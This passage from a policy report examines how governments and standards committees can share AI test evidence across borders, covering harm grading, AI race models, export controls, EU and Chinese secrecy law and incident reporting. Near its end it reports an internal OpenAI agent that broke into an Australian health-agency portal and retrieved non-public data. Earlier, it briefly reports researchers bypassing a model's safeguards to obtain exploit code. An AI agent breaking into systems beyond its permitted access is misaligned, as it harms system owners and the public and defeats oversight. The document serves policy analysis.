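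Removing the names gives limited protection because so few companies build frontier models. Someone who knows which company is about to release a model could guess whose results raised the average. The institute could reduce the risk further by reporting only the finding that matters, such as how much doubling the computation increased the success rate.

For evidence about a single model, waiting until the model is released is often the least disruptive safeguard, because the evidence's grade drops at that point. A delay of a few months matters little to the formal standards bodies, which take years to finish a text. It matters more to an AI safety institute that is trying to update its guidance before the next generation of models arrives. Waiting doesn't work for models that a company uses internally and never releases.

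### How far to trust the grades

Thurnherr's tiers and the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues are judgements based on argument and historical examples. Neither paper measures how often a type of disclosure has led to harm, which would be hard to do because a rival that benefits from a leak has a strong reason to hide it. The grades are best treated as a way to organise discussion. If each grade comes with a sentence on who could misuse the item and how, other delegates can challenge the reasoning.

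A grade for harm is also not enough to decide whether to share information, because the decision depends on the benefits too. Guest and Williams do not say how much weight to give proliferation against benefits such as fewer accidents, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to future work. Thurnherr considers benefits only in broad terms. A committee may reasonably accept some risk to share a fact that determines the main number in a standard, but refuse the same risk for background information.

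The categories are broad as well. "Evaluation results" covers both a model's tendency to produce false statements and its ability to help make a nerve agent, and only the second is likely to need much protection. Thurnherr acknowledges this and expects narrower categories to leave fewer items marked as unclear.

Grading items one at a time can miss what they reveal together. Three committees might separately release the length of a training run, the compute and the amount of data, each considering its own figure harmless. A rival could combine the three figures to make the rough capability forecast that Belfield describes. Somebody therefore has to grade all the papers a country has released, taken together.

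Finally, information can become more or less sensitive over time. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, which made the instruction a valuable elicitation technique. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some reasoning models now have it built into their standing instructions, so there would be no benefit in keeping it secret today. By contrast, a plan for testing whether a model can run a cyberattack from start to finish becomes more sensitive once models can do it.

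The recipients of the information change too. Thurnherr expected the scheme to need frequent revision as countries join or leave the Network and institutes gain new powers. The move of CAISSI staff to the White House, if it goes ahead, would be another such change. A grade should therefore have a review date and name the recipient.

### What a released model reveals anyway

The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises doubts about how much secrecy protects. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended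 distillation in July as a standard technique.

Reuters's sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies lost much of their lead through the answers their models gave to users, even though they kept their weights and training methods secret. But if other causes explain more of the Chinese developers' progress, as the other two sources suggest, distillation is weaker evidence that secrecy failed.

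On either account, a committee paper that reports a released model's score adds little to what a rival can learn by using the model. The score might show which model is most worth copying, but public benchmarks already show that. This weakens the case for withholding results on released models from a committee that includes China.

The argument does not apply to everything on the committee's list. Ordinary use will not reveal how well an unreleased model performs, where testers planted the weaknesses in their simulated network, or how a company guards its weights, so secrecy still matters for these.

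### When disclosure can steady a rivalry

Governments sometimes reveal their capabilities on purpose, and Guest and Williams note that such disclosures have had a stabilising effect in the past. Arms control, for example, can reduce each side's fear of a surprise attack. Disclosure can also correct exaggerated fears. A country that overestimates its rival may race to match capabilities the rival does not have.

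*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the missile race of the 1950s as an example. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

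But more information can also intensify a race. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led the United States to speed up its own programme, which put a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not test it.

#### Models of a single race

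*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made an early case against openness. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

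Suppose two rival teams each think the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. According to the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both, because teams that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead.

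This ranking changes if the enmity is half as strong and capabilities differ by at most half of what a team could gain by dropping its precautions. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, with a risk of 67% compared with 78%. Total ignorance is still the safest case in the model, but developers test their own systems, so this case has little practical use.

Emery-Xu and colleagues change the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model of two states, luck matters too, and the chance that state i beats state j is

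P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here k is a state's performance, again its capability minus its safety, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is zero, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows, a state with even a tiny lead becomes certain to win.

Knowing each other's capabilities now leads states to compete less if they are far apart and to take more risks if they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In one of the paper's examples, with strong enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Nobody knows where the race for frontier AI falls on this scale, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify.

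#### Models in which rivals can react

The teams in both of these models choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fixed rate. Each firm can limit its speed to that rate, and it can start racing if it sees the other go faster.

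Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to maintain. If firms see each other's capabilities only when models are released, a firm can race in secret until then. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and rivals see a firm's progress six months late. A firm that cheats would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. At intermediate levels of disaster risk, restraint is possible only if this delay is short enough. Regardless of the delay, the firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

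Ding models a laboratory that finds a danger and must decide whether to warn people. A warning helps defenders, but a competitor may also take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In a worked example with invented numbers, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger warn the public, compared with 28% of the others, and the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings.

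The danger falls sharply when laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially. In the same example, the competitor then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reporting system reduces the risk of an accident more than six times as much as it does without confidential warnings. This assumes that the confidential reports never reach the competitor. Paying laboratories to issue public warnings brings more warnings but can also make the competitor more likely to speed up after each one.

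#### What the models leave out

The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about luck, hostility and the chance to react, and a committee cannot measure any of these in the real race. Guest and Williams reach a similar view, and they consider national security a stronger reason to worry about capability disclosure than racing is.

All four models also leave out proliferation. In them, a firm or state that learns a rival is ahead may change how fast it works, but it never learns from the disclosure how to build a better AI system. Any support the models give to openness therefore applies only to disclosing capabilities. A government could accept this argument for openness and tell a rival how its best AI system scored, while still refusing to explain how testers obtained the score.

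## Checking what the law allows to cross borders

Each item on the committee's list needs a legal check as well as a grade for harm. A government may judge a test score harmless and still break its own law by sending it abroad. Conversely, a method for getting better hacking performance out of a model could help criminals, but American export rules generally let anyone share it once a researcher has posted it online.

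These laws mostly bind whoever sends the information, so delegates have to check their own country's rules before they circulate a paper or answer a question. Whether they can share the information usually depends on who produced it, who will receive it and whether it is already public.

### American export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main American export rules for commercial technology. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing a controlled design to Paris is an export, and explaining it to a French citizen at a meeting in Washington is a "deemed export" to France unless that person is a US permanent resident.

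Most technology needs no licence for most destinations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an item needs a licence depends on its entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Unlisted technology can usually go to China without a licence, but exporters need one to send some or all items to the companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List.

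Much of the evidence a committee wants is probably not subject to export controls. Nobody can build a model just from knowing that it succeeds on 40% of attempts, so a score hardly counts as "technology" in the legal sense. Elicitation methods come closer to meeting that definition. The control list also covers some tools and know-how behind "intrusion software", with exceptions for people reporting vulnerabilities or responding to an attack. The materials for a cyber test therefore need more careful checking than its results.

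#### Published information

Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts unclassified technology and software that are available to the public without limits on passing them on. They can be made available through a website, library or conference open to the interested public, or through a publication that anyone can buy, so ISO standards qualify despite their paywall. A working draft that only national delegations can read does not qualify on this ground.

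Publishing evidence is a simple way to share it with a committee whose members come from different countries. Once a company publishes a graph, the export rules no longer apply to it, and an American delegate can show it to Chinese colleagues without a licence. But the company can then no longer limit who reads it.

#### Standards meetings

BIS had to write special rules for standards after it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei's engineers sat on many of the committees that American companies attended. Some American companies stopped contributing because they could not tell whether explaining a proposal in front of Huawei required a licence.

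In June 2020, BIS allowed companies to share some technology with Huawei without a licence in order to develop or revise standards. In September 2022, it extended the permission to every organisation on the Entity List and added some software. The permission covers items not on the Commerce Control List, items with only the lightest controls, and certain encryption technology. The work must aim at a published standard. BIS revised these rules again in 2024, so delegations should check the current wording.

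The permission probably covers most of what people say in a meeting about AI vocabulary or management. It is less useful for security and cyber testing, where some know-how is more strictly controlled. BIS also wrote it as relief from the Entity List, so it would not obviously lift a licence requirement the Commerce Department had imposed on a particular model.

#### Model weights and what models write

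A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled where companies store advanced model weights. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the rule covered every country but placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. It applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. A company planning to send weights abroad should find out which is right, because officials could start enforcing the rule if it was never rescinded.

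A test report normally contains a model's answers rather than its weights. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats these answers as a separate and largely neglected problem for export control. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. On that theory, a transcript in which a model writes attack software might need a licence even if the model did not.

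### Classified and nuclear information

US officials can classify information that the government produces or controls if its release could damage national security. They can therefore classify a report by CAISSI, the US government's testing center (formerly CAISI), on its test of a model. They normally cannot classify a company's report on the same test unless it draws on classified material. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new. Publishing classified information does not remove the restrictions on it, because the export rules exempt published information only if it is unclassified.

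Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The same process determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Agencies may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, but the order does not mention foreign governments or standards bodies. An international committee could therefore choose a cyber threshold without seeing the one the United States already uses.

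De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could publish the threshold and keep the tests secret. Export rules have done this for decades, with public limits on encryption key length and computer performance. An AI threshold based on capability would be harder to publish safely, because describing the capability that triggers it may reveal something about the test.

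Nuclear information has the strictest rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of their nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. These restrictions apply even if no one has marked the information as classified. By its wording, the Act also covers a weapon design that a private person or an AI model produces without government help. Courts have never settled how far this coverage extends. In 1979 the government won a temporary ban on an article in the magazine *The Progressive*, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

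The United States can give such data to another government only under an agreement that meets the Act's conditions, such as its 1958 defence agreement with Britain. SC 42 has no comparable agreement, so evidence from nuclear-related tests of an AI model could reach the committee only after American officials had removed or declassified the restricted parts.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

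In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export rules against particular AI models for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general users, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. The requirement covered any export or transfer of the two models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so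 it suspended access for all of them.

The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order blocked access to something attackers could already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

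Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. Its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also ended the requirement for deemed exports. Users regained access on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

#### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on both a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to support attacks gave officials some factual basis for worrying about this. But the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and the firm found no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreigner.

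The legal argument depends on whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received the model's technology. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

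The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates a reply from Commerce that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. But export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should likewise not make access to a model a controlled release.

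This defence works well for ordinary users, but foreign evaluators may see much more, such as a model's internal activations. An official could more easily argue that this access reveals the underlying technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that controls could cover indirect use, for example through an internal tool that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. Two institutes running a joint test would therefore have to check their shared software as well as their staff.

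Members of Congress asked Commerce about its legal authority to issue the letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over it on 23 June. The head of BIS later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A foreign institute could therefore lose access to a model almost overnight because of a confidential letter that only one department had reviewed.

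#### What changed for foreign partners

The summer framework under Executive Order 14409 is formally voluntary. Developers can give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The executive order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export-control order made the framework mandatory in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch in July, after what De Mooy describes as a two-week gated rollout.

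The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the government's review, developers would keep models in high-security environments, restrict employees' access and log everyone who used them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

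*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the United States had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. An official told Politico that the policy was for the United States to review every new frontier model first. This was a large change in practice, because the British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June.

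*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House dropped the request in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The reversal concerned Britain, and two days later *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the unresolved issues. The administration had meanwhile issued another executive order and an industry accord on 29 September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Foreign institutes will find an arrangement based on private requests harder to plan around than a law, because it has no published text to consult.

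Less American evidence may reach other countries as well. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the June order, the administration told the center, then still called CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the instruction stands, committees will lose a source they could cite without permission. Brookings, a think tank, argues that the export-control order also strengthened other governments' wish for AI that does not depend on the United States. Countries that build their own models would have more evidence to contribute, but also more secrets to protect.

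### The EU's confidentiality rules

The European AI Office may hold a fuller account of an American model than any foreign institute, but Article 78 of the AI Act limits what the office can do with that information. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the integrity of investigations. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties also cover documents from developers of general-purpose models, including the reports they send to Brussels.

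Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries' regulators if the exchange is necessary and follows any relevant international and trade agreements. The foreign regulator must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or the member state that guarantees adequate protection. Medicines regulators already use similar arrangements.

This does not help a drafting committee much, because SC 42 is not a regulator and the AI Office cannot use paragraph 5 to send it a company's results. The British institute and CAISI might not qualify either, since they test models but have little or no power to regulate them. The AI Office could more plausibly publish a general finding drawn from many companies' reports, if readers could not work out any one company's secrets from it.

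American rules can also reduce what the AI Office receives. A new order could force companies to redact more of their reports under the Code of Practice's national security exception. European delegates face export rules of their own when they send information out of the EU. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items covers emails containing listed technology, although it exempts information in the public domain.

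### China's controls

A Chinese delegate has to consider several overlapping laws. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, covers matters of national security and interest, including science and technology, that officials have restricted to certain people for a set period. The revision also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. Even routine test results from a delegate's state laboratory could count as work secrets.

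The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, regulates data according to its importance. Anyone sending "important data" abroad may first need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration eased this rule in 2024, so companies no longer have to treat data as important for the assessment unless an authority has told them, or announced publicly, that it is. The law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval. This ban does not cover giving data to a standards committee, but it might cover giving compliance evidence to a foreign regulator that asks a Chinese developer for it.

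China has a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted, and exporting the restricted ones requires a licence. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. The rules cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation. A separate Export Control Law, from the same year, applies to military and dual-use technology. It covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide such technology to foreigners, much like the American rule on deemed exports.

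Chinese rules from 2021 also complicate cyber tests. People in China may not give undisclosed vulnerabilities in network products to foreigners other than the product's maker. Makers that learn of a flaw in their own products must report it to the industry ministry within two days. If a foreign institute's test materials contain a real, unfixed flaw in a Chinese product, reporting it to the company could therefore also disclose it to the Chinese government. Test designers can avoid this by planting flaws in software they wrote themselves.

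Because several of these categories are broad, a cautious Chinese expert may say nothing even when the law would allow an answer. A committee could get more answers from Chinese members by sending written questions well before a meeting, so they have time to seek approval.

### Trade secrets and voluntary access

The United States, China and the EU all belong to the World Trade Organization, whose agreement on intellectual property sets a common test for trade secrets. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Elicitation methods and an unreleased model's scores can easily meet this test. A company can share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. But if it lets dozens of delegations circulate the secret without a duty of confidentiality, it will struggle to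 show that it took reasonable steps.

Trade-secret law differs from classification and export control because the company that owns the information can permit its disclosure. Without that permission, an American official who discloses a company's confidential information risks up to a year in prison, unless another law authorises the disclosure. Officials therefore have a personal reason to refuse a committee's request, even when they think sharing the information would do no harm.

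Institutes that rely on voluntary access usually also accept contractual limits. Executive Order 14409, for example, envisages terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A limit on use matters even if nothing leaks, because an institute that received data to assess one model may have no right to reuse it to support a standard.

Anthropic's commitments after the June shutdown favour its home government. The company promised designated US agencies earlier access to models and safeguards, quick notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and threat reports before publication. It also offered tests and tools that the government could apply to other developers. The commitments don't include any foreign government, although Anthropic hoped they could become a template for global coordination. An institute that wants its test results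 to support standards should negotiate for that use before testing starts, for example by reserving the right to publish combined results once the models are released.

### One test report on its way to a drafting group

Suppose CAISI has tested an unreleased American model on the simulated company network. Its report describes the method and includes a graph of success against computation for several unnamed models. It also gives the new model's score, full transcripts with the elicitation methods, and an annex on the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. An SC 42 working group with European and Chinese members asks for the report because its draft standard has to specify a minimum amount of computation.

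CAISSI would first check whether the report is classified, since a classified report can't be shared further in that form. It would send the nuclear annex to officials who can recognise restricted data, and leave the annex out of anything meant for the group. If some results came from the government's classified benchmark, CAISSI would have to remove those too, or ask the responsible agency to declassify them.

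It would then read its agreement with the developer. The named score is likely to be a trade secret until release, and the agreement may forbid using the score for standards. Sharing the graph also requires permission from every company whose models contributed to it.

The graph and the description of the method probably contain no technology controlled under export rules, but the transcripts might if they show how to write attack software. CAISSI would also check whether any Chinese member works for an organisation on the Entity List. If one does, the permission for standards work may cover the unlisted material, but probably not the attack software.

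Even then, the White House could object to sending results abroad while it was still reviewing the model. CAISSI would have to ask the White House, because the framework is unpublished.

| Part of the report | Main legal obstacle | What the group could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | Classification, if it draws on the government's benchmark | An unclassified description |
| Graph combining unnamed models | The companies' agreements, and possibly the unpublished framework | The graph, once the companies and the government agree |
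| The new model's score | Trade secrecy and the access agreement | Nothing before release, unless the company and the government consent |
| Transcripts and elicitation methods | Export rules and the access agreement | Only extracts that pass both checks |
| Nuclear annex | The Atomic Energy Act | Nothing |

The European members cannot avoid these limits by asking the AI Office for the results. Even if the developer later sends the office similar results in its Model Report, Article 78 will bar the office from sharing them with the working group. The simplest option for CAISSI is to wait until the model is released and then, with the companies' agreement, publish the graph and a short description of the method. The exemption for published information would then cover both, and every delegation could use them.

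A Chinese member wanting to reply with results from a Chinese model would first have to get the developer's consent and check the results against the rules on state secrets, data and technology exports. Only then could the group compare the two sets of results.

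## Standards for vocabulary, management processes and incident reporting

CAISSI would have to remove most of its test report before the working group could see it. A committee that writes definitions or management procedures seldom has this problem, because it can start from texts that anyone can read. A blank form for reporting AI incidents seldom raises the problem either. But a form that a developer has filled in needs much more careful handling, because it may describe an unfixed weakness or identify a customer.

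### Agreeing on words

Developers' published safety frameworks show why common definitions would help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks, some of which use the same word for different things. Microsoft rates a model's risk as "critical" if the model makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI rates a model that gives novices meaningful help with a known threat one level lower, as "high", and keeps "critical" for more extreme cases, such as a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. If both companies told a regulator about a "critical" model, they could be describing very different abilities.

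The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A committee can identify these differences and agree on one definition without learning how any model scored.

Rivals have worked together on this kind of text before. Bucknall and colleagues point to the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in 2024. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part, along with the EU and the United Nations. The report was meant to establish a shared understanding of existing research, so no country had to contribute secrets.

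Terminology can still cause political trouble. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But the Chinese State Council's account of the same agreement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI" throughout. A glossary could treat the two terms as equivalent. Without one, a company might wonder whether a rule on "super intelligence incidents" covers an ordinary chatbot.

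### Writing management procedures

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, give named people responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on people, and correct its procedures when they fail. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation that leaves one out must explain why. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Much of its structure comes from older ISO standards on subjects such as information security, so the drafters had little need for any developer's secrets.

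ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a hospital that buys an AI system as well as to a company that trains one. For rules specific to frontier AI, a committee can turn to the published safety frameworks. METR counted how many of the twelve include each element:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its framework | 12 |
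| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation of a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The committee could adopt the first few elements with little argument and spend its time on the last few. The frameworks come from several countries, including South Korea (Naver), the United Arab Emirates (G42) and Canada (Cohere). None of the twelve companies is Chinese, but a think tank under China's industry ministry has released voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed, so Chinese delegates also have public material to bring.

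### Why cooperation on procedures carries little risk

Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as low-risk because they mostly record what every party already knows. They add that governments may agree more easily on outcomes than on specific actions, because outcomes require less technical detail.

This reasoning weakens as the text gets more detailed. A rule that developers must investigate suspicious use of their models reveals nothing useful to an attacker. But if the rule required staff to investigate after ten suspicious requests in an hour, an attacker could avoid an investigation by sending only nine.

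A company can comply with vague wording while changing very little. Under Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, the company "aims" to share relevant information with appropriate authorities if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced and sharing would help safety. The framework's sentence sets no deadline and names no authority, and the company decides what is relevant. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly lets an organisation choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified developers could accept very different dangers. Its annex calls for a plan for telling users about incidents but sets no time limit.

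A committee can often make a procedure stricter without adding sensitive detail. For example, it can require a named official, a 72-hour deadline and a record that an auditor can inspect, none of which helps an attacker. The details that need protecting are about how a company detects and stops misuse.

States and companies can also steer the drafting to their own advantage. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to stop governments from favouring local firms. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this has given China a justification for imposing ITU standards that Chinese participants had largely pushed through and benefited from on foreign companies operating there. They consider such cases exceptions and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

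Relying on published frameworks gives companies a less visible kind of influence, because they chose what to include. A standard that copies only the elements the frameworks share would leave out elicitation, since five companies omitted it from theirs. The committee should not treat that omission as evidence that elicitation is unimportant. Poor elicitation can cause evaluators to underestimate a model's abilities, which can undermine every later decision about the model.

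### Defining an incident

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common definition of an AI incident. It is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. In 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory for reports that follow it. The criteria cover matters such as what happened, what harm it did and which AI system was involved.

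Developers do not have to report incidents to the OECD, and its framework is useful mainly because it would let countries compare their records. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private. A shared definition would help make national systems compatible, but countries would still have to agree which incidents are serious enough to report and who should receive which information about them.

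Existing laws and agreements answer these questions differently:

| Arrangement | What triggers a message | Who tells whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | An AI incident or hazard | Nobody has a duty to report | No deadline |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm, or a serious security breach involving the model | The developer tells the European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
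| California's SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | No particular event | Member companies tell each other | Continuing |
| US-China channel | A "serious incident", so far undefined | One government tells the other | Promptly |

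A European incident report must contain far more than a Californian one. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code's requirements include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company must update the report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

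California's shorter report would be easier to share with another government, but that government would learn less from it about preventing a similar incident. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary that combines their details. An international committee could use that summary freely.

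According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese rules from 2023 focus on illegal content. Providers of generative AI must remove it, retrain the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. A Chinese regulator could therefore hold many incident reports but few about cyberattacks or loss of control. If it exchanged yearly totals with the European AI Office, the two figures would hardly be comparable.

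### What a completed report can reveal

A break-in at an Australian government website shows how much detail a real incident report can contain and how slowly it can be passed on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released in November. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

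| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
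| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

The email explained how the model had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, and what the model could then read. Services Australia needed these details to find the flaw. If OpenAI had published them that day, anyone could have looked for the flaw before the agency fixed it. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached personal information.

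Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that sending the notice to a generic address was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the break-in to 18 July, a month later than the date in the released documents. His office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only nine days after the email arrived, so the government caused some of the delay. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

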